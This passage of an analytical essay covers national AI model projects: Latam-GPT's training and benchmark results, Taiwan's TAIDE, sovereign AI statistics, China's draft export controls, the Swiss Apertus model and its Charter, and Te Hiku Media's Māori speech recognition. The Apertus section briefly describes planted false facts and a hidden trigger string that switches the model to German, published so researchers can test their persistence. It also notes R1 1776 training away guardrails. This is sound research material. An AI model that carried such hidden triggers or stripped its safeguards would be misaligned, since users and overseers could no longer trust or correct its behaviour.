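Florez estimates that the run takes six days on 128 H200 processors and costs $360,000. Six days looks too short, because each processor would have to perform 1,900 trillion operations a second, nearly twice what an H200 can reach at 16-bit precision. A similar project in Singapore trained a Llama model of the same size on 200 billion tokens, using 64 H200s for 200 hours and 128 H100s for 495 hours, according to Hugging Face's *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B*, for a total of 76,160 GPU-hours. At the same speed,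 300 billion tokens would take about 114,000 GPU-hours, or 37 days on 128 processors. This would cost $343,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, so Florez's price is plausible.

The main obstacle for Latam-GPT was the number of operations, whereas for R1 1776 it was memory. Full training of a 70-billion-weight model needs about 1.12 terabytes, which just fits on eight H200s, not counting working memory. A university with eight H200s might be able to fit the model, but the run would take more than a year and a half.

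### What the model gained and lost

CENIA released the weights without test scores. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* (Araujo, 2026) uses independent tests in Spanish to compare Latam-GPT with Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B and two newer, smaller models. All scores are out of 100.

| | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (regional knowledge) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
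| Trueque (regional knowledge) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional reasoning) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |

CHOCLO is a set of 104,847 questions that CENIA's own project derived from Wikidata, a public database. With so many questions, a gain of 1.9 points over Llama, or about 2,000 more correct answers, is not chance. Trueque has only 500 questions, collected from people who chatted with a public test site, so a gain of 2.6 points on it could easily be chance.

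Araujo credits the regional text with Latam-GPT's lead over the newer models on CHOCLO, but most of its lead over Gemma didn't come from CENIA's training. Latam-GPT scored 8.2 points higher than Gemma, and Meta's Llama assistant, which had none of that training, scored 6.3 points higher. Llama's larger size may explain much of its lead over Gemma.

The losses were bigger than the gains, with Latam-GPT scoring nearly 16 points below Meta's assistant on academic subjects. Araujo suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new text erodes what a model learned earlier, but could not confirm it because CENIA has not published the version from before supervised fine-tuning. Florez's slides support the suspicion, showing that accuracy on MMLU fell from 73 to 63 per cent during continued pretraining. They also show experiments with smaller updates and with scientific text mixed back in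 to protect older knowledge.

### Did its values change?

None of these tests measures values. EQ-Bench comes closest, but it has models rate how strongly the characters in a dialogue feel certain emotions, not judge what the characters should do. A model could know Peruvian food well and still judge a quarrel between a daughter and her parents the same way Meta's assistant does.

The LatamGPT Team says it aims to better cover the region's expressions, references and contexts. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* describes a broader aim, presenting the project as an attempt to reflect local cultures and histories "rather than importing Silicon Valley’s assumptions". The test results are relevant to the team's stated aims but not to this broader one.

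Latam-GPT's values probably differ from those of Meta's assistant. The team started from the pretrained model, which lacked the conduct Meta had trained into its assistant, so the team had to supply its own. Given what Bhatia and colleagues found about supervised fine-tuning, whoever produced CENIA's examples probably influenced how Latam-GPT talks about abortion or immigration, intentionally or not. The team has not disclosed where the examples came from.

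The regional text may also have had a more lasting effect than a small fine-tuning set could. Ji and colleagues link a higher ratio of pretraining data to new data with more fragile changes, and the ratio for Latam-GPT's continued pretraining is only about 50, far lower than in Open Character Training. This is some reason to expect a durable change, but it doesn't indicate the direction of that change.

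Anyone with a few processors could compare Latam-GPT's answers with those of Meta's assistant on the 550 opinion questions that Bhatia and colleagues used, since the weights of both models are public. Separating the effect of the regional text from that of the fine-tuning examples would require the intermediate version that CENIA has kept.

CENIA shaped the model's values by running the training, and the partner institutions influenced them through the texts they supplied. The project has not described a procedure for deciding what the assistant should say when its partners disagree, as they are bound to when the corpus covers Cuba, Venezuela, Chile and Argentina, among others. Speakers of Indigenous languages such as Quechua have gained little so far, because the model works mainly in Spanish and Portuguese. Marca Chile reports that Indigenous languages will be added gradually.

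Florez ended the presentation by asking who decides what gets fine-tuned, censored, priced out or deprecated. The question was about the owners of foreign models, but a Bolivian teacher could reasonably ask CENIA the same question.

### A state that did want different values

In 2023 Taiwan's government launched TAIDE, a $7.4 million project that trained Llama models further on Taiwanese government and media data. CNAS (2024) reports that one goal was to counter Chinese chatbots, which by law must follow "core socialist" values, by offering one closer to Taiwanese culture and facts. According to Lawfare, the project used processors at Taiwan's National Center for High-Performance Computing.

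Much of that protection came from the choice of Llama, which Meta had never trained to follow Chinese law. Finding out what the $7.4 million added would require comparing TAIDE's answers on topics such as the island's legal status with those of unmodified Llama and of Chinese models. Taiwan could have got some distance from Beijing's values just by downloading an American model, though it would also have taken on whatever the model had learned from Meta's data.

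### Fifty national language models

Latam-GPT and TAIDE follow a common pattern. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) keeps a Sovereign AI Index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China that aim to make a country more self-reliant in AI. As of January 2026, the index had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models (Chavez, 2026, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*).

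Governments and their partners disclosed how they built 40 of the 50 projects. They trained 17 from scratch, based 19 on existing open-weight models and used both approaches for four. Some of the 23 projects that used existing models tried several, for a total of 36 disclosed uses. Llama accounted for 14 of these, the French company Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six, Alibaba's Qwen for five and OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper for three. American firms supplied the models for nearly two thirds of the uses.

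These figures are good evidence that governments find open weights useful, since without those weights at least 19 projects would have had to train from scratch, rely on a closed provider or give up. They are weaker evidence about authority over a model's values, because the index records who paid for a project and which model it started from, but not whether the project changed the model's answers. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists culture as one motive, alongside economic growth and independence from the United States or China. A ministry that wants a cheap translator for tax forms, for example, may not care how the model answers questions about the death penalty.

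Newer figures suggest that governments are concentrating on infrastructure rather than data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. Of the projects added in the first half of the year, 80 per cent concerned infrastructure such as data centres, and 5 per cent concerned data. Only one government in five backs a project with an explicit data component. A government that buys processors but neglects training examples may have the hardware to retrain a model and little material to train it on.

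A state can also have authority over a model without its citizens having any. Chavez counts 37 of the 50 projects that have published their weights, 11 of them with some restrictions, and six more that have promised to. Once the weights are published, a province or a patients' group can retrain the national model. Three projects are closed, including Oman's Moein, which the government uses internally. Regional governments are also starting their own projects, with six new ones in the first half of 2026 in places such as Bavaria, Tamil Nadu and Sarawak.

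### When the supplier stops publishing

Latam-GPT's developers collected its data and trained it in Latin America, but they started from Meta's weights. The project's Hugging Face page, *LATAM GPT*, nevertheless describes the model as "built entirely in the region". Chatham House, the London policy institute, considers relying on foreign open models significantly better for middle powers than relying on proprietary ones, but warns that it may still be a form of dependence.

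A project that builds on another developer's open model depends on outside developers again when it needs a new base model. *Latxa* (2024), which describes a Basque model built on Llama 2, suggested that the same recipe would produce better Basque models as stronger base models appeared. This plan is sensible as long as someone keeps publishing stronger base models.

Meta may stop releasing the weights of its new models. Chavez reports that Alexandr Wang, the company's AI chief, said its new model Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". In internal reviews, Muse Spark's chemical and biological capabilities had crossed Meta's threshold for high risk before the company added safeguards. If Meta keeps its later models closed for similar reasons, the supplier behind 14 of the 36 uses in the index will have stopped releasing open models for reasons unrelated to Chile,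 Greece or Indonesia, which have all built on Llama.

Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach to Qwen, which governments adopted for one new project per quarter in 2025. It still released Qwen3.8 with open weights, so it has not made the closed approach a general policy. But a ministry planning its next model cannot be sure that Alibaba will publish the weights of Qwen3.8's successor.

Some governments have concluded that they should train their own models. CNAS finds that about 40 per cent of the model projects it tracks now start from scratch, a record share, and attributes this to fear of being cut off by foreign providers. Switzerland's Apertus is one of the models trained from scratch. All these models lag far behind the best, and about two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

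### China's draft export controls

A government can also restrict exports of AI technology. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three are in AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Companies would need a licence to export a restricted technology and could not export a prohibited one.

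In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), a set of answers to journalists, the ministry explained how the rules would apply to models. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. The table applies the ministry's answers to the main ways a foreign government might obtain a Chinese model.

| Form of access | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
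| Weights already published | Outside the controls |
| New open release of a restricted technology | Automatic licence, in most cases granted on filing |
| Restricted model installed abroad | Subject to export control |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version running on a user's device | Outside the controls |

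The draft would change little at first for someone who downloads weights. Everything already published stays available, and a Chinese developer could go on publishing new models after filing with the ministry. However, the easier licensing presumably does not apply to technologies on the prohibited list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the list would include the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data. DeepSeek and Alibaba probably did not train their public models on such data.

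According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, since June. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the best future models in China. For open releases, the ministry's October draft is close to the lenient end of that range.

Even with automatic licences, every open release would have to go through the ministry, so officials could later tighten the conditions without building a new system. The draft also favours the kind of access that gives foreign users the least authority over a model's values. A Chinese company could offer a restricted model to the whole world through an API without a licence, but would need one to install the same model on a foreign government's machines. Through the API, that government could use the model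 but could retrain it only as far as the company allowed.

Political alignment may also come to matter. The commerce ministry promises extra help with technology exports for capacity-building among members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* counts 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. It says Chinese labs reported no pressure to close their models, but expresses doubt that the consensus for open weights is as durable as the labs believe.

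Public consultation closed on 15 November, and a final version of the list does not appear to have been published by early December. Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, stating the recipient, the country and the purpose. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. The procedure is therefore letting open models through for now.

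### Weights that nobody can recall

Defenders of open weights reply that a supplier cannot take back what it has already published. Meta's decision about Muse Spark did not remove any copies of Llama 3.1, and the Chinese draft does not cover technology already in the public domain. Meta can enforce its licence against those who break it, but it cannot switch Latam-GPT off or change its answers overnight. Even if every developer stopped publishing weights, anyone with enough machines could still retrain Kimi K3.

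The reply is right about control over a given model, but that model's knowledge goes out of date. Llama 3.1's knowledge ends in December 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B*, so Latam-GPT's base was already two and a half years out of date when CENIA released the weights. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo argues that such a project is limited by the abilities of its base model. Gemma 4, with less than half as many weights, scored 37 points higher on academic subjects. It is also cheaper to run, because its weights take up about 62 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and fit on one H100, while Latam-GPT's take up 140 gigabytes.

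Values do not go out of date the way facts do. What a hospice teaches a model about refusing treatment will be as good in 2030 as in 2026, and the hospice can supply recent medical facts in the prompt. But its nurses may prefer a newer assistant that reasons better, which would leave the hospice with full control of a model that nobody uses. Latam-GPT already faces this competition. Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page showed 891 downloads in July 2026, which is few for a region of more than 600 million people, although one download can serve many users.

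A government can reduce the problem by treating the weights as replaceable and keeping the materials it used to shape them. Araujo thinks the corpus and the tests will outlast Latam-GPT itself, because other developers can use them with any model. The same is true of a constitution or a set of examples that express particular values. Maiya and colleagues gave the same characters to models from three companies, so a ministry that loses access to new Llama models could use its examples with Gemma or Mistral instead. It would no longer depend on any particular supplier, though it would still need at least one to keep publishing good models.

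How easily a government can move to a newer model depends on what it wants to change. Giving a newer model of the same size Latam-GPT's regional knowledge would cost about another $360,000 by Florez's estimate, and CENIA would again have to keep the model from forgetting other things. Repeating a round of value training as large as the one in Open Character Training would take about 13 GPU-hours on A100s for a model with 70 billion weights. The ministry would then have to test the new model's values again, since a different base model may respond differently to the same examples.

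## Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch

Switzerland's public universities avoided dependence on a foreign base model by training their own. The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the technical universities EPFL in Lausanne and ETH in Zurich with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), released Apertus in September 2025. It has versions with 8 and 70 billion weights, each available as a pretrained model and as an assistant. Because the team chose the text for every stage of training, Apertus gives a good idea of how much control a public body can have over a model's values and what resources that takes.

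### Six million GPU-hours

*Apertus*, the project's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), estimates that pretraining the larger model on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 50 times the estimate for Latam-GPT's continued pretraining. The run used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia GH200 processors in Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, for about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures and downtime. The team thinks a repeat, including such overheads, would take about 90 days on 4,096 processors, or 8.8 million GPU-hours.

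At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, this much computing would cost between $18 million and $27 million. CSCS provided it as a public grant, but a group without a national supercomputer would have to pay for it. The report names 102 people, including 12 advisers. Some of them worked on faults in the processors' drivers and the operating system that few organisations have the staff to diagnose.

Fine-tuning the same model takes far less. The team's supervised fine-tuning used about 4.2 million examples of at most 4,096 tokens each, so one pass took at most

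6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.71 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 7.2 × 10²¹ operations,

or about 1/940 of pretraining. The table adds a run as small as the one in Open Character Training. The GPU-hours for the two smaller runs assume the 723 tokens per second that each processor handled during pretraining.

| Training of the 70-billion-weight model | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 6.74 × 10²⁴ | 6 million | $18 million |
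| Supervised fine-tuning, at most | 17 billion | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 6,600 | $20,000 |
| One character, as in Open Character Training | 14 million | 5.9 × 10¹⁸ | 5 | $16 |

For the extra $18 million or more that pretraining costs, a developer gets to choose what the model reads.

### Choosing what the model reads

Most of the text came from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web pages. The team first removed pages whose owners did not want AI companies to use them. Website owners can specify what automated programs may collect in a file called robots.txt. The team checked this file, as it stood in January 2025, for the million English and million non-English sites with the most text. If a site blocked any AI crawler on the team's list, they deleted all its pages going back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the rest.

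The procedure lets website owners exclude their own sites from the training data. It does nothing for people who write on other people's sites, such as the members of a patients' forum. It may also change the mix of opinions in the data. If newspapers opt out more often than hobby bloggers, for instance, the data will contain less journalism.

Other filters involved more direct value judgements. The team used a classifier to score pages in nine languages for hostility over race, gender, religion or disability, and for violence and abuse, then dropped the worst 5 per cent in each language. For the 20 largest languages other than English, they kept only the pages that another classifier rated as most structured and rich in knowledge, at first the top third and later the top tenth. A filter like this favours textbook prose and the outlook of people who write textbooks. Smaller languages had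 too little text to spare, so the team did not apply these filters to them.

Apertus was pretrained on text in 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of that text was not in English. But the 40 largest languages account for 97.6 per cent of the documents in FineWeb-2. The other 1,771 languages therefore made up only about 1 per cent of the pretraining text. FineWeb-2 also has more documents in Russian than in German, the language most Swiss people speak.

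The team had collected Swiss court decisions, parliamentary debates and Romansh texts, but left them out to keep pretraining as neutral as possible. Anything distinctively Swiss in the model's values therefore had to come mainly from post-training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues recognize that others can easily undo post-training, citing R1 1776 as an example of developers training away a model's guardrails. They give this as a reason for filtering the pretraining text.

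### A charter for disputed questions

The team drafted the Swiss AI Charter for questions on which people disagree, and its first version dates from August 2025. Its 11 articles fill a little over two pages and draw on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, federalism and consensus.

The Charter prescribes how the assistant should handle subjects such as abortion, immigration and Taiwan, but takes no position on them. The assistant should avoid "taking sides too soon", while still distinguishing the defence of fundamental rights from partisanship. It should favour consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones, and gradual steps over abrupt ones. When values conflict, it should avoid established harms before pursuing uncertain benefits, and be wary of anything irreversible.

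These rules are less neutral than they look. A preference for gradual steps favors people who are content with the present law on assisted dying over people who want to overturn it. The exception for fundamental rights settles little, because people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about which fundamental right is at stake.

### From charter to training data

Only 226 of the 4.2 million supervised fine-tuning examples were questions and answers based on the Charter. Nearly 299,000 came from WildChat, the OpenAI chat logs that made models more neutral in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments. Some of Apertus's reserve on political questions may therefore come from OpenAI rather than from Swiss tradition. The team filtered the fine-tuning data for the names of other AI developers, partly to keep Apertus from imitating their style, but filtering for names can leave opinions in the data.

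The Charter played a larger part in the next stage, preference training. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B sorted the training prompts into ordinary and controversial ones. After additions from other collections, there were 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones. The sorting was rough, matching human labels on 73 per cent of 800 test prompts. The human volunteers, all from EPFL and ETH, were unanimous on only 52 per cent of them.

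Several Llama and Qwen models then answered the controversial prompts, sometimes using a persona based on the Charter. Apertus also wrote ten answers to each prompt. Qwen3-32B was given the full Charter and rated every answer from 1 to 9, without giving reasons.

The training method, called QRPO, turns these ratings into ranks. For a prompt x and an answer y, let R be the share of Apertus's own ten answers that scored no higher than y. Training minimises

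[ R − b log Z − b log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]², with Z = b(e^(1/b) − 1).

The probabilities π₀ and π have the same meaning as in direct preference optimization, and b limits how far the model may move. The expression reaches zero when

π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) = e^(R/b) / Z.

The team's settings made b about 0.03 on average. At that value, an answer that scored at least as high as all ten would become 33 times as likely, and the probability of one in the middle of the ranking would fall almost to zero. In practice, training moves the model only part of the way to this target, and the ranking determines the direction.

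Qwen3-32B's judgement therefore mattered a great deal, as GLM 4.5 Air's did in Open Character Training. The Charter doesn't settle which of two courteous answers about Tibet is more neutral, so that choice was left to a Chinese company's model. For the ordinary prompts, the team used an existing scoring model built on Meta's Llama. Apertus was trained from scratch rather than from a foreign base model, but its training still relied on foreign models to judge which answers were good.

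The prompt that the team recommends for the assistant also includes a summary of the Charter. LM Studio's *apertus v1.5*, a download page for the 2026 version, still includes this summary, along with an instruction to emphasise consensus-building and federalist principles. Anyone who runs the model can delete this text.

### Asking Swiss residents

To test support for the Charter, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through an ETH laboratory and Prolific, an online survey platform. The results cover only the respondents who passed a basic attention check, about 88 per cent. Each respondent read the 11 articles in random order and rated how far AI chatbots should follow each one, on a five-point scale from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not".

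Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3 per cent, excluding neutral answers, but the 11 separate rates they print average 96.4 per cent. Support was still high with neutral answers included, with 90.8 per cent of responses favourable. The printed percentages imply about 185 answers to each question, more than the stated sample, so the exact number of respondents is unclear.

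But the survey was too easy to pass, because hardly anyone objects to accurate answers or to preventing harm. A charter from OpenAI or Alibaba might have scored as well. Respondents judged each article as a whole, although some articles contain eight or nine separate rules. They did not choose between rival drafts or see how the model would apply an article to a real dispute. People who sign up for paid online studies or for studies at a university laboratory may also differ from the rest of the population.

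In a second task, respondents ranked the articles by importance. They put verified facts and sound reasoning first, and also ranked preventing harm and human control highly. The article on collective decision-making, which covers consensus, subsidiarity and gradual change, is the most recognisably Swiss part of the Charter, but it ranked among the lowest. The team concluded that the Charter captures shared Swiss values, but the respondents seem to have cared most about the parts that are not distinctively Swiss.

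### Does a university speak for citizens?

Several people involved in Apertus have described it as public in its aims as well as its funding. Imanol Schlag, its technical lead, described it as "built for the public good" in EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*. Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, who directs a Swiss AI institute, said in USI's *Apertus* that the aim was for the model's answers to align with the principles of Swiss democracy.

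The project has a better claim to speak for the public than a foreign company does, because public institutions employ most of the team, a public computing centre provided the machines, and anyone can read and criticise the Charter. But researchers wrote the Charter, not elected representatives, and respondents could only approve or disapprove of what was written. Public funding makes a university answerable for its spending, but it doesn't authorise the staff to decide how an assistant should discuss assisted dying.

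The team has said it will let other institutions and communities revise the Charter. Slides by Schlag (2026) from May include plans to "align to Swiss values" and for communal red-teaming, in which many people try to provoke bad answers. In September, the team also gained access to feedback that users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton, choose to share, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Such feedback can reveal answers that people dislike, but the team still decides what to do about them.

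### What a minority can change

Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, has about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties. The team's fine-tuning data included about 46,000 Romansh examples, roughly 200 times as many as for the Charter. When translating the standard written form into German, Apertus scored 44.7 out of 100 for overlap with human translations, compared with 35.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com, reports that Apertus's Romansh has since improved markedly. The Romansh umbrella organisation says its own translation system contributed to the improvement.

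The Romansh speakers' organisation could therefore help change what the shared model does in its language. Changing the model's values is harder, because a group that thinks the Charter protects small communities too little can only try to persuade the team. But the group could retrain a copy without anyone's permission. Repeating the full supervised fine-tuning on the 8-billion-weight model would take at most about 700 GPU-hours, or some $2,000, and a narrower change would cost much less. The group would then control its own version, but most people in Switzerland would still use the team's.

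### Is the result measurably Swiss?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested what Apertus knows about Switzerland, how it handles stereotypes and how often it fulfils harmful requests. The table compares the larger assistant with two open-weight models of similar size.

| | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwitzerlandQA, knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| BBQ, avoiding social stereotypes | 67.4 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
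| ToxiGen, recognising implied hostility | 70.3 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| HarmBench, direct harmful requests (lower is better) | 10.3 | 24.7 | 13.1 |

On the team's own test, Apertus showed less knowledge of Switzerland than the American and Chinese models. It fulfilled fewer direct requests for harmful help, but was worse at recognising implied hostility towards groups. These differences provide little evidence about whether Apertus is more inclined to seek consensus, respect local decisions or prefer gradual change.

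A direct test would be to ask all three models, and a copy of Llama with the Charter in its prompt, the 550 opinion questions from Bhatia and colleagues. If that copy answered much as Apertus does, pretraining from scratch would have added little to the assistant's everyday behavior, even if it helped with independence. Apertus might still follow the Charter more consistently when users push back or when someone removes the prompt, as the trained characters in Open Character Training did.

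### What the data and code add

Apertus is a fully open model. The team published the weights, including copies saved during training, along with the training code, the filters, the fine-tuning data, the tests, and scripts for rebuilding the pretraining text. The OSAI Index, which checks AI developers' claims of openness item by item, confirms that the weights are available "in many stages" and that the code is public. The model comes with an Apache 2.0 licence and a separate acceptable-use policy, but a participant in *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, points out that someone who receives a redistributed copy needs to follow only the licence. The team therefore has little legal control over what others do with the model.

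Outsiders can use the training data to investigate where a stance came from. A religious minority that finds Apertus dismissive could search the training text for passages about the group. It could also run the toxicity filter on its own websites to see whether the filter flags frank discussion of persecution as toxic. A university could redo the post-training without the Charter and measure what the Charter changed. Latam-GPT's developers have not published enough to allow this kind of test.

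During pretraining, the team also added 50 documents for each of several false facts about Pokémon, and conversations that taught the model to switch to German after a particular string of characters. They did not reinforce either in post-training. They published the documents so that any researcher can check how well these small changes survived. Such checks would help show whether post-training can remove what a model learned in pretraining.

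Full publication also lets other groups change part of the pretraining without repeating all of it. The team kept the size of each update steady for most of the run, then reduced it over the last 1.5 trillion tokens while switching to its best text. Another group could start from a copy saved before that point and finish the training on text of its own choosing. At the speed the team recorded, this would take about 60,000 GPU-hours for the smaller model, or $180,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, and nearly ten times as much for the larger one. A national library or a large foundation could afford either.

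The team compared eight mixtures of text by finishing the training of a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of each. At the efficiency of the main run, each test takes about 800 GPU-hours, or $2,400. The team scored the mixtures on standard benchmarks, so their effect on the model's opinions is still unknown. A similar test that measured opinions would be a cheaper way to show whether the effort was worthwhile.

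### Who has reused it

*Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year and has found practical uses, but that weaknesses on key tasks still make it less competitive. The Swiss AI Initiative has since presented Apertus 1.5, which accepts images, reasons before answering and handles longer texts.

The clearest case of adapting Apertus is in Ticino, Switzerland's Italian-speaking canton. The Swiss AI Initiative announced in March 2026 that a fine-tuned version provides in-house translation there. This shows a regional body working with a national model, but translation is a skill rather than a value, and the fine-tuning needed only the weights.

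Apertus's own development is better evidence for the benefits of publishing data. The team took much of its fine-tuning data from OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, two fully open projects of the Allen Institute for AI. To compare their design with OLMo 2's, they also trained it on the exact text from the start of OLMo 2's pretraining, and found that it reached the same accuracy in predicting text with 30 to 46 per cent fewer tokens. They could not have made that comparison with OLMo 2's weights alone. But the team had 102 people and a supercomputer, and groups with fewer resources might not be able to use published data as well.

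## Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster wary of open release

Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has built its own speech recognition for the Māori language. It declines to publish the recordings behind it because, in its view, openness mostly helps people who already have resources. Speech recognition transcribes speech and involves no moral judgements, so the dispute is about data rather than a model's values. But the same objection applies to open weights if only people with ample resources can retrain them.

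### Three hundred hours in ten days

Within a generation, the share of Māori who spoke the Māori language fell from 90 to 12 per cent, according to 1619 Education. The government, which had long suppressed the language, made it an official language in 1987 and later began funding tribal radio. Te Hiku opened in December 1990 and belongs collectively to five tribes. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of recordings, many of elders who had grown up speaking Māori, but transcribing them by hand was slow.

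Te Hiku won a government grant in 2018 to teach computers the Māori language, which required recordings of people reading known phrases. *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022) recounts that the team contacted dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to whichever community group submitted the most recordings. The team collected 310 hours of speech in ten days. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases. They averaged about seven minutes of speech each, although one teacher recorded 4,000 phrases. The prize cost about $16 per hour of speech, excluding staff time.

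The prize money attracted speakers, but so did Te Hiku's promise to look after the recordings as a kaitiaki, or guardian, while the speakers kept ownership. A company offering the same prize might have collected much less.

The table compares the first system with the one described in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues) and *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024).

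| | First system | System in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open software used | Mozilla's DeepSpeech | Nvidia's NeMo |
| Languages | Māori | Māori and New Zealand English |
| Training data | nearly 400 hours | about 5,000 hours |
| Word error rate on Te Hiku's own test | 27% | 10% |

An earlier talk abstract from the University of Cambridge reports a 14 per cent error rate for the DeepSpeech system, presumably on an easier test. A 2026 article, *Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values*, reports Te Hiku's accuracy as 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English.

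Eleven people worked on the project, nine of them Indigenous, and they trained the later model from scratch. It has 120 million weights, compared with 1,550 million in the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper. At 16 bytes per weight, training it takes about 1.9 gigabytes of memory, not counting working memory, which a gaming computer can provide. Te Hiku has far more memory than that in the eight A100 processors on its premises. It still depends on Nvidia for hardware and software, and on the state for much of its funding. According to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, the government funded Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project, for seven years from 2020.

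### Who noticed the mistake

Word error rate compares a machine's transcript with a correct one:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words in the correct transcript. The formula counts all mistakes equally, which caused trouble when Te Hiku tried to fix a fault in its model.

The model tended to drop text when a second speaker joined a conversation. A new version reduced this fault and the overall error rate, but Te Hiku's language specialists noticed that it no longer handled the local dialect properly. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h". Earlier versions had still spelt their words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned "whakamua", meaning forward, into "haka mua", which makes no sense. The error rate formula counts this as one wrong word and one extra word, which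 adds 1 percentage point in a 200-word passage, so improvements elsewhere can easily hide it.

The team held back the new version because Te Hiku is accountable to the five tribes whose speech that version had garbled. They suspected that 930 hours of added English had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter "h". They solved the problem by adding about 90 hours of regional Māori from the volunteers' recordings and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the two languages.

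This was a small decision about whose speech should count as correct. Two or three language specialists, who knew the archive and the families in it, could reject a model even if it scored better. A laboratory elsewhere with a thousand times the computing power would probably have released that model.

Public tests would not have helped much. The widely used FLEURS test has only four Māori speakers, and Duncan and colleagues judge two of them to have poor pronunciation. The speakers read sentences translated from Wikipedia, some with beginners' grammar. Te Hiku built its own test from 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930. As Te Hiku's model improved on those four native speakers, it got worse on FLEURS.

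Te Hiku does not give outsiders access to its test, so they cannot check the 10 per cent figure. Its staff wrote the test and both trained and graded the model. They are probably the best judges of the language, but they have an interest in the result.

### A licence based on guardianship

The Kaitiakitanga licence sets out Te Hiku's terms for sharing its data. Kaitiakitanga means guardianship, which here includes duties to the people in the recordings, their ancestors and their descendants. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, a 2022 article by Te Hiku, explains that the licence covers both the data and the tools made from it. Any benefit must go back to the source of the data, and Te Hiku decides on access requests according to Māori custom.

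Te Hiku Media's licence acknowledges the importance of open-source technology but objects that most indigenous people, including most Māori, "may not have access to the resources that enable them to benefit". It adds that if the broadcaster simply opens its data and knowledge, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

The terms for Te Hiku's online tools prohibit surveillance, tracking and using the service to build collections of Māori text or speech, according to Kukutai (2024). The last prohibition bars a company from using Te Hiku's transcriptions to assemble the dataset that Te Hiku declined to give it.

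The Māori technologist Amber Craig raised the same concern at a November workshop, arguing that a community loses value when it keeps handing data to large companies (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Even Creative Commons, which promotes open licences, accepts in a statement on cultural heritage that some heritage material may not be suitable for open access.

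### Does equal permission favour the rich?

The licence's reasoning has three steps.

1. Open release gives everyone the same permission.
2. The benefit from a permission grows with the resources of the person who holds it.
3. Open release can therefore widen the gap between those with resources and those without.

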